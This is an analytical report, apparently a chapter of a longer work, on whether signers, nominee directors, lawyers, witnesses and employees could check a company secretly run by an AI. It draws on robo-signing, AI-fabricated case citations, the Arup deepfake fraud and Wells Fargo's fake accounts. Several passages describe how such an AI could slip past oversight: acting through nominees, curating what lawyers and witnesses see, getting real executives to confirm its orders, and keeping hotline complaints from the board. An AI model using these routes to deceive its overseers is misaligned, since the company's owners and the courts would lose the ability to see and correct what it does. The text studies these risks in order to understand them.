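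Until then, courts had mostly accepted the affidavits without question. A dissenting judge in the Supreme Judicial Court of Maine's *Federal National Mortgage Ass'n v. Bradbury* (2011) pointed out that a Florida court had penalised GMAC for the same practice in 2006. Stephan was still signing affidavits in the same way in 2010.

Most of what the signers swore to may still have been true. The Federal Reserve and three other regulators reviewed about 2,800 foreclosure files at 14 servicers. The borrowers were seriously behind on their payments, and the servicers generally had the documents to prove their right to foreclose. But the regulators did not examine full payment histories, and they found some foreclosures that should have stopped, for instance because the borrower had just filed for bankruptcy or was keeping up with a trial repayment plan. Ally said its own review found no factual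 misstatements, according to HousingWire's *Former GMAC servicer Ally cleans foreclosure process citing defects*.

Signing documents unread does little harm as long as they were prepared correctly. The signer is there to catch the ones that weren't, and the affidavit on Bradbury's loan was one of them. The dissenting judge noted that it left out an agreement that had changed the loan's terms. Stephan's computer system showed whether a loan had been modified, but he did not know whether the affidavits he signed ever mentioned modifications.

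### Who was punished

The Maine trial court found that GMAC had submitted the affidavit in bad faith and ordered Fannie Mae to pay $23,779.36 towards Bradbury's legal costs; Stephan paid nothing. The state's top court called the affidavit an example of "a reprehensible practice" but upheld the refusal to consider contempt, noting that no American court had ever imposed contempt sanctions under the rule in question. The signers evidently worried about prosecution. When HUD's investigators tried to compel testimony from 18 Ally employees, lawyers for all 18 objected, citing their clients' constitutional right against self-incrimination.

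Prosecutors concentrated on the people who had organised the signing. Lorraine Brown ran DocX, a firm that prepared mortgage documents for servicers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Executive at Florida-Based Lender Processing Services Inc. Sentenced to Five Years* reports that she went to prison over more than a million fraudulently signed and notarised documents. DocX employees had forged the signatures of authorised colleagues, and some temporary workers signed thousands of documents a day. The Los Angeles Times' *New Nevada law spurs big drop in homes entering foreclosure* (2011) reported that a Nevada grand jury had indicted two managers at DocX's parent company on 606 counts for allegedly directing a similar scheme, while four notaries faced lesser charges.

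If an AI had organised the signing, prosecutors could not have charged it. They would have had to look for a human who set up the signing or knowingly let it continue. If they found no one, only the clerks would have been left to charge.

### Directors in name only

Stephan also signed as a vice president of MERS, the mortgage industry's electronic registry. MERS did not pay him, and he had never visited its offices, attended its board meetings or reported to anyone there. He held the title because GMAC's legal department had assigned it to him. He was in effect a nominee, a person who holds an office in name and acts on another's instructions.

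Nominee directors are paid to sign for whole companies. Some arrangements are lawful and open, as when a foreign owner needs a local resident on the board, while others exist to hide the owner. Typically, the nominee promises to act only as instructed, gives the owner a power of attorney to run the company, and signs an undated letter of resignation that the owner can use at any time.

In *Official Receiver v Vass* (1999), the High Court in London disqualified a resident of Sark, a tiny island in the English Channel, who was a director of more than 1,300 companies. Someone who works 1,800 hours a year could give each company less than an hour and a half a year. The judge held that nobody could carry out a director's duties on that scale. The use of nominee directors continued elsewhere. In 2012 the *Guardian*, the BBC and the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists identified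 28 people who between them were listed as directors of more than 21,500 companies.

Courts hold nominees to the same duties as other directors. Britain's Companies Act 2006 requires every director to exercise independent judgment and reasonable care, and the English courts held in the *Barings* litigation that directors who delegate must still understand the business well enough to supervise it. In *Francis v. United Jersey Bank* (1981), a director of a family insurance brokerage had never read its accounts, which showed her sons withdrawing millions of dollars of clients' money. The New Jersey Supreme Court held her estate liable because she should have read the accounts and objected, and it rejected the idea of a "dummy" director with no responsibilities.

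Such judgments are rare because somebody usually has to lose money and then decide that suing is worthwhile. Even then, directors may avoid liability. In 2011 a Cayman Islands judge ordered two directors of the failed Weavering hedge fund, both relatives of its founder, to pay $111 million for signing whatever they were sent. An appeal court reversed this in 2015 because it found them negligent, and the fund's rules made directors liable only for wilful neglect or default. Delaware corporations can also excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty. Britain has more than five million registered companies but disqualifies only about a thousand directors a year, for all kinds of misconduct, and most cases begin only after a company has become insolvent.

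### What an identity check proves

Companies House, the British registrar, long accepted largely whatever names people sent it. Since 18 November 2025, new directors of British companies have had to verify their identity before taking office, and existing directors had to do so over the following year. The rule also covers people with significant control, such as those who own more than 25% of the shares. Most people verify online by matching their face to a passport or similar document, or go through an authorised agent such as an accountant.

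Identity verification makes it much harder to appoint an invented person or use a stranger's name without permission. It also links all of a director's appointments to one verified identity, so the registrar can more easily spot someone who holds a thousand of them. An AI running a British company would now need a real person willing to verify their identity as director, rather than a made-up name.

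A nominee is a real person and so passes the identity check honestly. The law does not limit how many directorships one person can hold, and the check does not test whether directors understand the business or make its decisions. Companies must separately report who controls them, but they report only people and legal entities, so an AI that instructs the nominee is not itself listed.

### Someone to blame and someone who checks

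Requiring a human signature is useful even if the signer reads nothing, because it provides someone to blame. Bradbury's lawyer could expose GMAC's methods only because there was a named person to question. But to scrutinize a document, a signer also needs time to read it, some information from a source other than whoever wants the signature, and a reason to refuse. Stephan had too little time and only GMAC's own records to check against. The manager at Wells Fargo made time, but her superiors took it away. A professional nominee who refuses to sign loses the client, and so would anyone a company pays to be the accountable human for its AI.

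Signatories at an AI-directed company may have time to read what they sign. The chief executive and finance chief of a listed company, for example, certify only four reports a year. But if an AI writes the report, keeps the ledger behind it and answers the officers' questions about both, they can study the report for a week and learn only what the AI disclosed. People who sign documents in bulk would be even less likely to notice who was in charge. Stephan's affidavits reached him through a computer system, and nothing in his routine would have shown whether a lawyer or a program had written them.

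Personal liability can make people more careful, and the best evidence is from Nevada. A state law that took effect in October 2011 required an affidavit based on personal knowledge before a foreclosure could begin. It also made false statements a felony instead of a misdemeanour, according to Vegas Inc's *New law has stalled, not stifled, foreclosures*. *Banks want to alter 2011 Nevada foreclosure law* (Schwartz, 2012) reports, from the records of the state's mediation programme, that lenders issued 4,684 default notices in September and 80 in October. Other counts show a smaller fall, of 75% to 80%, but the head of the state's bankers' association said the remaining filings in the Las Vegas area came from private lenders and homeowners' associations, not banks. The banks had stopped before anyone was charged, since the two managers were not indicted until November.

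Fear of prison was probably not the only cause. The affidavit had to show who was entitled to foreclose, and after years of selling and repackaging loans, many banks could not easily find out. The attorney general accused them of holding back filings to pressure the legislature. Servicers also faced penalties under the law, not just their clerks, and HousingWire's *Potential felony charges make servicers pause Nevada foreclosures* describes a decision by companies rather than a refusal by individual signers. Still, the same industry had filed false affidavits for years in states where lying under oath was already a crime, and it seems to have become careful only once the penalty was specific and prosecution looked likely. By November 2012 filings had recovered to 1,417 a month, which consumer advocates took as proof that banks were sorting out their paperwork.

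The banks wanted an affidavit that their staff could sign without fear of liability. In May 2013 the Nevada senate considered a compromise that kept the criminal penalties but let signers base their "personal knowledge" on a review of the company's business records (Nevada Senate Committee on Judiciary, *Minutes of the Senate Committee on Judiciary*, 2013). The attorney general's representative confirmed that signers would need no expertise. Under such a rule, an employee of an AI-directed company could read the records carefully, swear to them truthfully and face no penalty, even if the AI had written every entry.

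## Lawyers and witnesses when AI writes the court papers

Almost any employee can swear to a company's records, and if one refuses, the company can ask another. A company that goes to court also needs a licensed lawyer. Because lawyers can lose their licences, they should in theory be one of the strongest checks on an AI-directed company, but since 2023 courts have caught hundreds of them filing papers that cited cases an AI had made up.

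### Who a company needs in order to sue

Suppose again that an AI directs a Delaware company and decides to sue a rival. A human being could bring the case without a lawyer, because a federal statute lets parties conduct their cases "personally or by counsel". A corporation has to use counsel because, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho explained, it is an artificial entity that cannot plead for itself. The usual authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Rowland v. California Men's Colony* (1993), although that case was about court fees. A prisoners' association wanted to sue without paying them, under a statute for any "person" too poor to pay. The Court held that only natural persons could use the statute, partly because corporations had for almost two centuries been able to appear in federal court only through licensed counsel.

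Lower courts apply the rule strictly. It binds even a company's president and main shareholder, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin (2005). Judge Murphy dismissed the appeal of a company that was fighting the forfeiture of a house in Houston solely because a non-lawyer had signed the appeal papers. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit (1976) justified the rule on the practical ground that a company can appear only through agents, and lawyers are agents whom the court can control. No American state admits software to the bar, so an AI cannot fill this role, and an AIC would presumably need a lawyer too. However, Wisconsin lets non-lawyers act for companies in its small claims courts, and parties in private arbitration can often choose any representative they like.

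Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, at least one lawyer in the case must then sign every complaint, motion and similar paper. By filing the paper, the lawyer certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that it has no improper purpose, that existing law or a serious argument for changing the law supports it, and that its factual claims have evidence behind them or probably will after further investigation. A judge can penalise a lawyer who signs without making that inquiry, even if the lawyer believed every word.

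Once the case is under way, the rival can demand to question the company itself under Rule 30(b)(6). The rival lists the topics, and the company must name one or more people to testify about them under oath. They can be directors, officers or anyone else who agrees to testify. They do not need to have seen the events, but the company must prepare them to report what it knows or can reasonably find out.

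Most lawsuits end in a settlement, and a lawyer cannot settle without the client's consent. Federal judges can order a company to have a representative present or available by phone to discuss settlement, and many local rules require that person to have full authority to settle. An AI could calculate the best offer and relay it to the representative during the meeting, and the representative would appear to the judge to be making the decision.

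England is less strict about requiring a lawyer, but a company still needs people to act for it. With the court's permission, an authorised employee can represent a company at trial. If a company signs its own claim, someone in a senior position, such as a director or manager, must sign for it and declare that the facts are true. The court can punish the signer for contempt if they did not honestly believe those facts.

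### Cases that never existed

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a serving cart had injured his knee on a flight. The case moved to a federal court where his lawyer, Steven Schwartz, was not admitted to practise, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed what Schwartz wrote. In March 2023 they filed a brief that cited decisions invented by ChatGPT. LoDuca had read the brief for style and flow but had not looked up any of the cases.

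Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find several of the decisions. When Judge Kevin Castel demanded copies, Schwartz and LoDuca supplied texts that ChatGPT had also made up. Castel fined them and their firm $5,000, writing that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (Hicks 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with such material. It held about 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By May 2026, Charlotin had counted 1,398. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, found 2,184 on 12 October, of which 1,492 were American. People representing themselves account for 885 of the American entries and lawyers for 587. Most courts do not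 let a company represent itself, so the lawyers' entries are the relevant ones here. They rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

These are decisions, many of which only warn the lawyer. They leave out errors that nobody noticed or that a lawyer corrected before filing, so the database cannot show how often signing lawyers fail as a check. It does show that hundreds of them failed at one of the easiest checks, since anyone can look up an American case by name in a few minutes. LoDuca's review was not much better than that of the mortgage employees who signed affidavits unread, although he had a law degree and only one brief to read. Richmond (2025), in *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement*, observes that lawyers often sign court papers without considering what the signature means.

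Some lawyers notice the errors in their papers and keep quiet. Vaquill describes a Colorado lawyer, Zachariah Crabill, who discovered before a hearing that his citations were fake, did not tell the court, and then blamed an intern. He was suspended for a year and a day, most of it on probation. Judges have since made clear that they punish concealment more heavily than the original mistake. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, decided in June 2026, a federal appeals court fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. The court said a lesser penalty might have been enough if they had admitted using AI and apologised when they tried to correct the errors.

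Judges do not always catch the errors either. In May 2026, in *Payne v. State*, the Supreme Court of Georgia threw out the trial court's order and barred a prosecutor from appearing before it for six months. Charlotin's entry for the case lists both the prosecutor and the judge as having used AI. In England, a barrister in a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies relied on a ruling that an AI had invented and attributed to a senior judge. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) cites the *Guardian* for this case. The *Guardian* also reported that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism had found at least 25 cases affected by undisclosed AI use or other AI problems this year.

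Avianca's lawyers could look for the cases in public sources, but a company's internal facts are not public. If the AI tells the company's lawyer that a rival copied a design in March, the emails and drafts that would disprove this may exist only in the company's files. The official notes to Rule 11 allow for cases where lawyers must rely on their clients for the facts. A conscientious lawyer can ask for the drafts but may see only what the AI discloses, like a finance chief whose ledger the AI keeps.

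Better AI could make a lawyer's signature even less informative. The UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found error rates of 17% to 33% in specialised legal research tools. Newer models probably invent fewer cases, which is good for the courts but removes the most obvious sign that a lawyer did not check a brief. Hicks also warns of arguments that subtly hurt the client, which the opposing side has no reason to point out.

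### Whom the company's lawyer serves

A company's lawyer represents the company, not the person who gives the instructions. Under Rule 1.13 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules, which most states have adopted in some form, the client is the organisation "acting through its duly authorized constituents", such as its directors and officers. If the chief executive tells the lawyer to do something that would unlawfully harm the company, the lawyer's loyalty is still to the company.

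Suppose the outside lawyer in the case against the rival gets an email from the general counsel, the company's top in-house lawyer, with instructions to settle for a token sum. The style is odd, nobody answers the phone, and the outside lawyer suspects that an AI wrote the email and that the settlement would benefit somebody other than the company.

The lawyer would first have to check whether the instruction was authorized. An AI holds no office, so it cannot instruct a lawyer in its own right, but the instruction could be valid if an officer with authority to settle cases chose to use an AI to make the decision or write the message. The only way to find out is to reach a human with that authority, preferably in person or on a phone number that did not come from the email. The duty to keep the client informed is another reason to do this, because telling an AI about a settlement offer does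 not necessarily tell anyone entitled to accept it.

If the officer confirms the instruction, the lawyer should not resist it just because the bargain is poor. Under the official comments to Rule 1.13, lawyers must ordinarily accept the decisions of a company's constituents, even when they doubt the decisions are wise. But the lawyer must act in the company's best interest on learning that someone associated with the company is breaking a legal duty to it, or breaking the law in a way for which the company could be blamed, and that substantial harm is likely. That normally means taking the matter to a higher authority in the company and, if necessary, to the board.

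The rule fits an AI awkwardly because it refers to an "officer, employee or other person", and an AI is none of these. A lawyer could still apply it to the human who passes on the AI's instructions, or to an executive who knows what the AI is doing and lets it continue. It would be perverse to read the rule as not applying at all, because the lawyer would then owe the company less protection from an AI than from a dishonest manager.

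Suspicion alone may not be enough to require a lawyer to report upwards, because that duty depends on what the lawyer actually knows. A lawyer can't avoid the duty by refusing to look, since the rules allow others to infer knowledge from the circumstances. But a busy lawyer who gets a plausible email with a lawful request from a client that pays its bills may never know enough to have to report. Federal rules are stricter for lawyers who advise listed companies on their securities filings, who must report credible evidence of a serious violation even if they are not certain.

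A report to the board helps only if the board is independent of the AI. Directors who routinely approve the AI's proposals may also approve the settlement, which would make the instruction the company's own. If the lawyer emails the report and the AI manages the directors' inboxes, the directors may never see it. If the board refuses to address a clear violation of law that is reasonably certain to seriously harm the company, Rule 1.13 lets the lawyer reveal confidential information as far as necessary to prevent that harm. The lawyer can also resign, and must if continuing would mean taking part in a crime or fraud.

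A lawyer's resignation mostly just delays the lawsuit, because the company can hire another lawyer. If the company fires the lawyer for objecting, the lawyer must take the steps reasonably necessary to make sure the board hears about the firing. But no rule requires the new lawyer to ask the old one what went wrong.

### Witnesses who repeat what they were told

A witness in an American federal court must swear or affirm to tell the truth, in a form meant to impress that duty on the witness's conscience. An AI can produce the words of an oath, but prosecutors cannot charge it with perjury, and the rules treat only persons as possible witnesses. A lawyer could type questions to it, but it might answer the same question differently the next time. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, says nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

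A human has to testify, but AI may still write the words. Bot Mutiny recounts an English assault case in which a police officer gave an interview transcript to Microsoft's Copilot and asked for the "most tear-jerking" victim statement possible, to get the highest sentence. The Court of Appeal upheld the offender's four-year sentence but said that no police officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way. The *Guardian* reported that the officer had been removed from frontline duty.

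The witness a company names under Rule 30(b)(6) is especially easy to influence, because the rule expects that person to learn the answers beforehand. In an AI-directed company, the AI could choose the documents, write the briefing and rehearse likely questions with the witness. Like a misled officer who certifies false accounts, a witness who honestly repeated a false briefing would commit no crime. Honest witnesses may also be more convincing than liars, because they have nothing to hide.

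Cross-examination can still reveal where the answers came from. The rival's lawyer can ask how the witness knows that the copying happened in March, who wrote the briefing and which documents it left out. If the witness used the briefing to refresh their memory, the judge can order the company to hand it over. If asked, a witness who knows that an AI prepared them has to say so or lie under oath.

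If the AI has hidden behind a human name, the rival can demand to question that person too. An invented executive cannot turn up. A real one who has been passing off the AI's decisions as their own would have to explain months of them to a hostile lawyer without help, which is a more direct test than most of whether that person actually runs the company.

The rival can also demand paper and electronic documents, which may include the AI's instructions and logs. These would show what the AI decided and what it told the humans. Companies often withhold sensitive material under attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications with lawyers. A federal court in New York has ruled that conversations with chatbots are not privileged, according to i24NEWS's *Courtroom 'hallucinations'* (2026). Courts may well treat material differently if a lawyer has an AI prepare it for the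 lawsuit.

A company usually searches its own files for the documents a rival requests, and the AI would probably do this search. A lawyer must sign the response after a reasonable inquiry, but would depend on the AI for the results, as with the facts in the complaint. The rival's best protection is to subpoena records that the AI does not control from banks, suppliers and former employees.

All of this depends on the case lasting long enough. Only about one in a hundred federal civil cases reaches trial. Lawyers question many witnesses before trial, but a case can settle before they do. An AI could avoid questions by having the company settle generously before anyone testified. The human with authority to settle would see the settlement as a sensible end to an expensive dispute.

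### Rules for evidence made by machines

An AI's conclusions can also reach a court without an expert to defend them. An expert witness who relies on an AI must show that its methods are reliable. But Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, points out that no rule squarely prevents an ordinary witness from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit. The hearsay rule generally stops witnesses from repeating what another person told them outside court, but an AI is not a person. Bellin proposes extending the rule to AI statements, so that courts would exclude some and admit others under the existing exceptions (Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) reproduces the abstract). Under that approach, a manager could not simply tell the court that the company's AI had concluded the rival copied the design.

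The federal committee's proposed Rule 707, published for comment in August 2025, would have applied the reliability test for expert testimony to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert. Many commenters thought this term was too broad, and they disagreed about whether an expert should always have to appear. In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule for now.

It produced a new draft limited to artificial intelligence. A party that wanted to use an AI's output in place of expert opinion would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances, other proof, such as convincing validation tests, would be enough. The party would also have to notify the other side in advance. If nobody could explain how the AI reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the evidence, though an expert could still get it admitted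 by showing a low error rate.

The committee wanted technical experts to examine this draft in the autumn and would have to publish it for comment again before adopting it. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years away, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Ontario may move faster. Wilbur (2026), in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, reported that the province expected the text of its draft rules in November.

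Even if the United States adopted Rule 707, it would cover only output that resembles expert opinion, such as the AI's estimate of how much the copied design had cost the company. It would probably not cover an ordinary ledger entry or delivery record, even one the AI had written. Under an existing rule, a qualified person can certify that a computer system produces accurate results, and its records then need no live witness to authenticate them. The other side can still argue that a record is wrong, but it has to find the evidence.

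The committee is also holding in reserve a draft rule on deepfakes, which are fabricated recordings, images or other items that pass as genuine. Normally, a witness who knows about an item can authenticate it. Under the draft, if the other side produced enough evidence that generative AI had fabricated the item, the party offering it would have to persuade the judge that it was more likely than not authentic. The witness's word would not ordinarily be enough, because someone who knows about the events can still mistake a good fake for the original.

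*Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a January 2026 survey of federal judges, 15 of the 931 who responded said a party had challenged a recording or image as a deepfake. The survey could not count fakes that nobody questioned. Brinsa also describes a federal case in Texas in which an informant's fabricated recordings led to an indictment, though nobody has established that AI made them. Prosecutors later dropped the case without explanation, and the fabrication came out in open court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice.

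## Employees who carry out orders: the Arup transfers and the Wells Fargo accounts

Employees who pay invoices, open accounts and ship goods are intermediaries too, and most companies need many more of them than they need directors or lawyers. An employee who gets an instruction from the boss on a video call usually has to decide alone, within minutes, whether to believe it.

Employees may carry out a harmful order because they see nothing wrong with it, or even though they see what is wrong. At the engineering firm Arup in 2024, an employee paid out about $25 million on the orders of impostors. At Wells Fargo, thousands of employees broke the bank's sales rules, many by opening accounts that customers had not asked for, because they felt they could not otherwise meet the targets their managers had set.

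### Fifteen transfers in a week

Arup is a London-based firm with more than 18,000 employees. In mid-January 2024, an employee in the finance department of its Hong Kong office received a message that appeared to come from the chief financial officer in Britain. According to the South China Morning Post, the message said the company had to carry out a secret transaction. The employee suspected phishing. HKU's *Engineering giant Arup falls victim to deepfake scam* (2024) recounts that a video call with several people who looked and sounded like colleagues then removed the employee's doubts.

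Everyone else on the call was fake. Police said the fraudsters had made the imitations from publicly available video and audio, as Business Insider India reports. Over about a week, the employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million to five bank accounts. The employee discovered the fraud after checking with head office. According to Hong Kong Free Press (2024), all the money had gone by the time police received a report on 29 January, and they had arrested nobody by early February. Arup said the fraudsters had not compromised any of its internal systems (Dezeen's *Arup victim of multimillion-dollar deepfake video scam in Hong Kong*).

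The employee was right to suspect the email and sensible to look for better evidence, but the fraudsters supplied that evidence too. Familiar faces on a video call would have been good proof of identity a few years earlier, when most criminals could not imitate several people at once.

People cannot reliably hear the difference either. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, played listeners recordings of real speakers and AI copies of them. Listeners thought a copy and the original were the same person about 80% of the time, and recognised an AI voice as artificial only about 60% of the time. The listeners did not know the speakers, and someone who has worked with the finance chief for years might do better. At Arup, however, recognising colleagues reassured the employee.

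Companies can guard against fake orders without relying on employees to spot a fake face or voice. In a call-back, the employee rings the person who supposedly gave the order, using a number already on file. This would have exposed the Arup fraud on the first day, because the real finance chief would have denied giving the order. The eventual check with head office worked in much the same way. Dual approval, where a second employee has to release the payment, is less certain to help. A second approver on the same video call would have seen the same faces, and one who was not on the call might have trusted the colleague who was, much as the mortgage signers trusted the teams that prepared their affidavits.

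### When the call-back confirms the order

An AI that secretly directs a company can draft a payment order and have the real finance chief send it, so it does not need to imitate the finance chief. Suppose the order is for the Delaware company to pay a consulting firm that the AI has chosen. If an accounts clerk rings back, the finance chief truthfully confirms the order. Like an identity check on a nominee director, the call-back does not show who made the decision. A second approver finds a signed contract, a matching invoice and enough money in the budget.

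A call-back might still catch an AI that sends orders from an executive's account without the executive's knowledge. But an executive who lets the AI handle most of their email may confirm an order they don't remember, assuming they approved it earlier.

The Arup orders were also odd in themselves, since they demanded secrecy and split a large sum into 15 payments. An AI director can mostly give routine orders, such as to renew a lease, pay a consultant or stop buying from a supplier. Each can be lawful and sensible on its own, even if together they serve a purpose the owners would reject. A clerk who suspected an AI had written one would have no obvious reason to refuse it.

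One objection is that no single employee has to see through the scheme. A company that acts for a hidden purpose will do many slightly strange things, and hundreds of people will each see a few of them. They talk to each other, customers complain, auditors compare figures, and eventually somebody tells a journalist. People gave all the orders at Wells Fargo, but it is a favourable case for this argument because the misconduct involved thousands of employees and millions of accounts, and much of it was plainly wrong to anyone who saw it.

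### Eight products for every household

Two investigations describe the scheme in detail. Wells Fargo's independent directors based their *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) on a law firm's 100 interviews and its search of more than 35 million documents. The directors had an interest in showing that managers had misled the board. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, charged five former executives in 2020. The OCC's *Notice of Charges for Orders of Prohibition* quotes much sworn testimony, but the charges are allegations.

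Wells Fargo's branches belonged to a division called the Community Bank, which Carrie Tolstedt led from 2007. By 2002 the bank was promoting a goal of selling each customer at least eight products, such as current accounts, savings accounts and credit cards, with slogans such as "Going for Gr-Eight". The division raised its sales goals every year until 2013, using the previous year's sales as the base. Unwanted accounts therefore raised the next year's target, which employees could meet only by opening more of them.

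Managers called the sales goals "50/50 plans" because they expected only half the regions to meet them. Daily reports ranked districts by sales, and some managers phoned their branches several times a day to check progress. In Los Angeles, district managers in costumes formed two lines, and branch managers ran between them to a whiteboard to report their sales.

Employees responded by opening accounts without customers' consent. Some moved a customer's money into a new account and back again to make it look used, a practice the bank called simulated funding. Others entered false phone numbers so that the bank could not survey the customers. One branch manager had a teenage daughter with 24 accounts and a husband with 21.

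Nobody knows how many accounts were unauthorised. In August 2017 Wells Fargo estimated that 3.5 million accounts were "potentially unauthorized", 67% more than its earlier estimate (Glazer, *Wells Fargo's Sales-Scandal Tally Grows to Around 3.5 Million Accounts*). An outside firm had looked for suspicious patterns in account use. Wells Fargo said the method erred on the side of customers, so the total probably includes some accounts that customers had wanted. But the bank could not review the earliest years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Wells Fargo’s estimate for unauthorized accounts jumps 67%, to 3.5 million* (2017).

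### Why employees complied

Unlike the Arup employee, who lacked a crucial fact, Wells Fargo employees who forged a signature or invented a phone number knew what they were doing. Most of those the bank dismissed admitted it. They often blamed the pressure to sell, and mentioned bonuses much less often. In early 2012, a banker who averaged about nine qualifying sales a day could earn an extra $250 a quarter, and one who averaged 13 could earn $800, a small reward for risking one's job.

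Wells Fargo employees faced a larger threat from missing sales targets than from breaking the sales rules. Between January 2011 and March 2016, the bank dismissed about 5,300 employees for breaking those rules. The OCC alleges that over a slightly longer period it dismissed about 8,520 for poor sales performance. The bank's head of investigations testified that a manager was almost certain to find out if an employee missed a target, but an employee who occasionally opened a false account was very unlikely to be caught. Honest employees who struggled to sell could reasonably conclude that cheating was safer.

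Senior managers seldom had to order anyone to cheat. The directors' law firm read 1,341 records of investigations that had ended in a dismissal or resignation, concentrating on cases that probably affected customers. Only nine records included an employee's accusation that a district manager, one level above the branch, had explicitly directed misconduct. Junior staff more often blamed their branch managers, some of whom gave such instructions while others only implied them. One employee recalled that when a manager remarked late in the day that the branch still needed a certain number of accounts, everyone understood what that meant.

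An AI director could get similar results in the same way. It could set ambitious targets, rank the staff and recommend dismissing the slowest, which are all ordinary management practices, and leave employees to work out how to meet the targets. Its logs might contain no unlawful instructions. It might not intend employees to cheat, although it would soon learn from complaints that they were cheating.

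### The employees who objected

Many employees spoke up. In December 2009, an OCC examiner saw a report on the bank's ethics hotline that listed 521 complaints about sales practices. Allegations of sales misconduct from all sources rose from 288 in the second quarter of 2007 to 1,469 in the last quarter of 2013. Employees also wrote to the bank's leaders. In a 2012 letter, one told Tolstedt and the general counsel that management had raised the goals to the "must cheat to achieve" level. The employee asked the bank not to investigate the local branch, saying the fault lay with upper management.

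The bank's own investigators had reached a similar conclusion eight years earlier. In a report of August 2004, they noted that cases of "gaming", or manipulating sales to meet goals, had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 that year. Employees felt that they could not meet their goals honestly and feared for their jobs. The investigators recommended that the bank consider reducing or abolishing the goals and stop threatening to fire people who missed them. The report went to the chief auditor and a senior employment lawyer, among others. A later memorandum to Tolstedt about the investigators' work left out the report's findings.

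Some senior executives objected. Lisa Stevens, who ran the West Coast branches, repeatedly argued that the goals were too high and encouraged poor-quality sales. Tolstedt's circle saw such complaints as attempts to negotiate an easier target. In April 2014 Hope Hardison, the company-wide head of human resources, told a risk committee that the division had done almost nothing about the problem. Tolstedt rang afterwards to accuse Hardison of bullying her staff.

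Senior critics seem to have suffered little more than this, and the board later credited their efforts. Two branch-level managers who reported misconduct lost their jobs. The Labor Department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which also handles whistleblower retaliation complaints, investigated both dismissals. The first case involved a Los Angeles manager who had reported suspected fraud to superiors and the hotline in 2010. OSHA (2017) ordered the bank to reinstate the manager and pay $5.4 million (Insurance Journal, *OSHA Orders Wells Fargo to Rehire Whistleblower, Pay $5.4 Million*, 2017).

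The other was a branch manager in Pomona, California, whom the bank dismissed in September 2011 after she reported that bankers under her were opening accounts without customers' knowledge. In July 2017 OSHA (2017) ordered the bank to reinstate her and pay $577,500. Wells Fargo said it would seek full hearings in both cases, and told HousingWire that it disagreed with the Pomona findings and that the order was preliminary. The orders, even if upheld, came six or seven years after the dismissals, so a colleague wondering in 2012 whether to call the hotline would have seen only that the manager was gone.

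The directors' lawyers did not find a pattern of retaliation, but only three of the 11 former employees they asked to interview agreed, and the lawyers still had files to read when the report came out. It is therefore uncertain how often the bank punished people for complaining, though it is much clearer that complaining rarely achieved anything.

Other employees left. Staff turnover in the division never fell below 30% a year between 2011 and 2015, and reached 41% in 2012. According to one witness, Tolstedt thought there were always people willing to work in the branches. When someone resigned rather than cheat, the bank hired a replacement and gave them the same target. Employees have much less leverage when they leave one at a time than when they threaten to leave together.

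### A pattern that many people saw

The argument that odd patterns are hard to hide is right insofar as employees, customers and investigators all noticed them, many of these people early. But the complaints went to departments that dealt with them one by one. Human resources had many records of sales misconduct but no way to combine them. The legal department handled individual lawsuits. Internal auditors rated the bank's detection of violations "Effective", partly because the bank caught employees and dismissed them.

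Managers who did see totals found reassuring explanations for them. When the chief executive, John Stumpf, asked for figures in November 2013, he learned that the bank was dismissing about 1% of the division's workforce each year for sales violations. He and other leaders took this as good news because it seemed to show that the other 99% were honest. The division's head of strategy found it "mind boggling" that the figure was so low. But the figure left out violators the bank hadn't caught and those it had dismissed in earlier years.

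The bank caught few cheating employees because it investigated few. From about 2012, a team used data to search for signs of simulated funding. The OCC alleges that in 2014 about 30,000 employees a month showed such signs, and that the bank set its threshold so high that it referred an average of three of them for investigation. Such activity can have innocent explanations, so the 30,000 were not necessarily all cheating, but the bank could not find out how many were by investigating so few. The division had also suspended this monitoring for about seven months from December 2013. The directors' report explains the pause as an attempt to find the root cause, while the OCC alleges that the aim was to limit dismissals.

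The board, which had the power to end the sales goals, knew less than the managers beneath it. Its risk committee asked for the total number of dismissals in 2015. The presentation it received mentioned 230 dismissals from one investigation, but not the total. The directors learned the figure of 5,300 in September 2016, when the bank settled with the authorities.

Concealing a pattern could be even easier in an AI-directed company. Tolstedt's division needed several cooperative executives to keep the figures from the board. An AI that receives the hotline reports, summarises them for managers and writes the board papers could do this alone, and could give each complainant a polite and plausible answer. An AI could also combine scattered complaints far faster than the bank's human resources department could, so one controlled by someone independent of the AI running the company might expose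 the pattern.

The employees would also have less to report. A customer who receives an unexpected debit card knows something is wrong, and so does the banker who ordered it. If an AI renewed a lease for its own reasons, customers and employees would see no comparable sign of wrongdoing.

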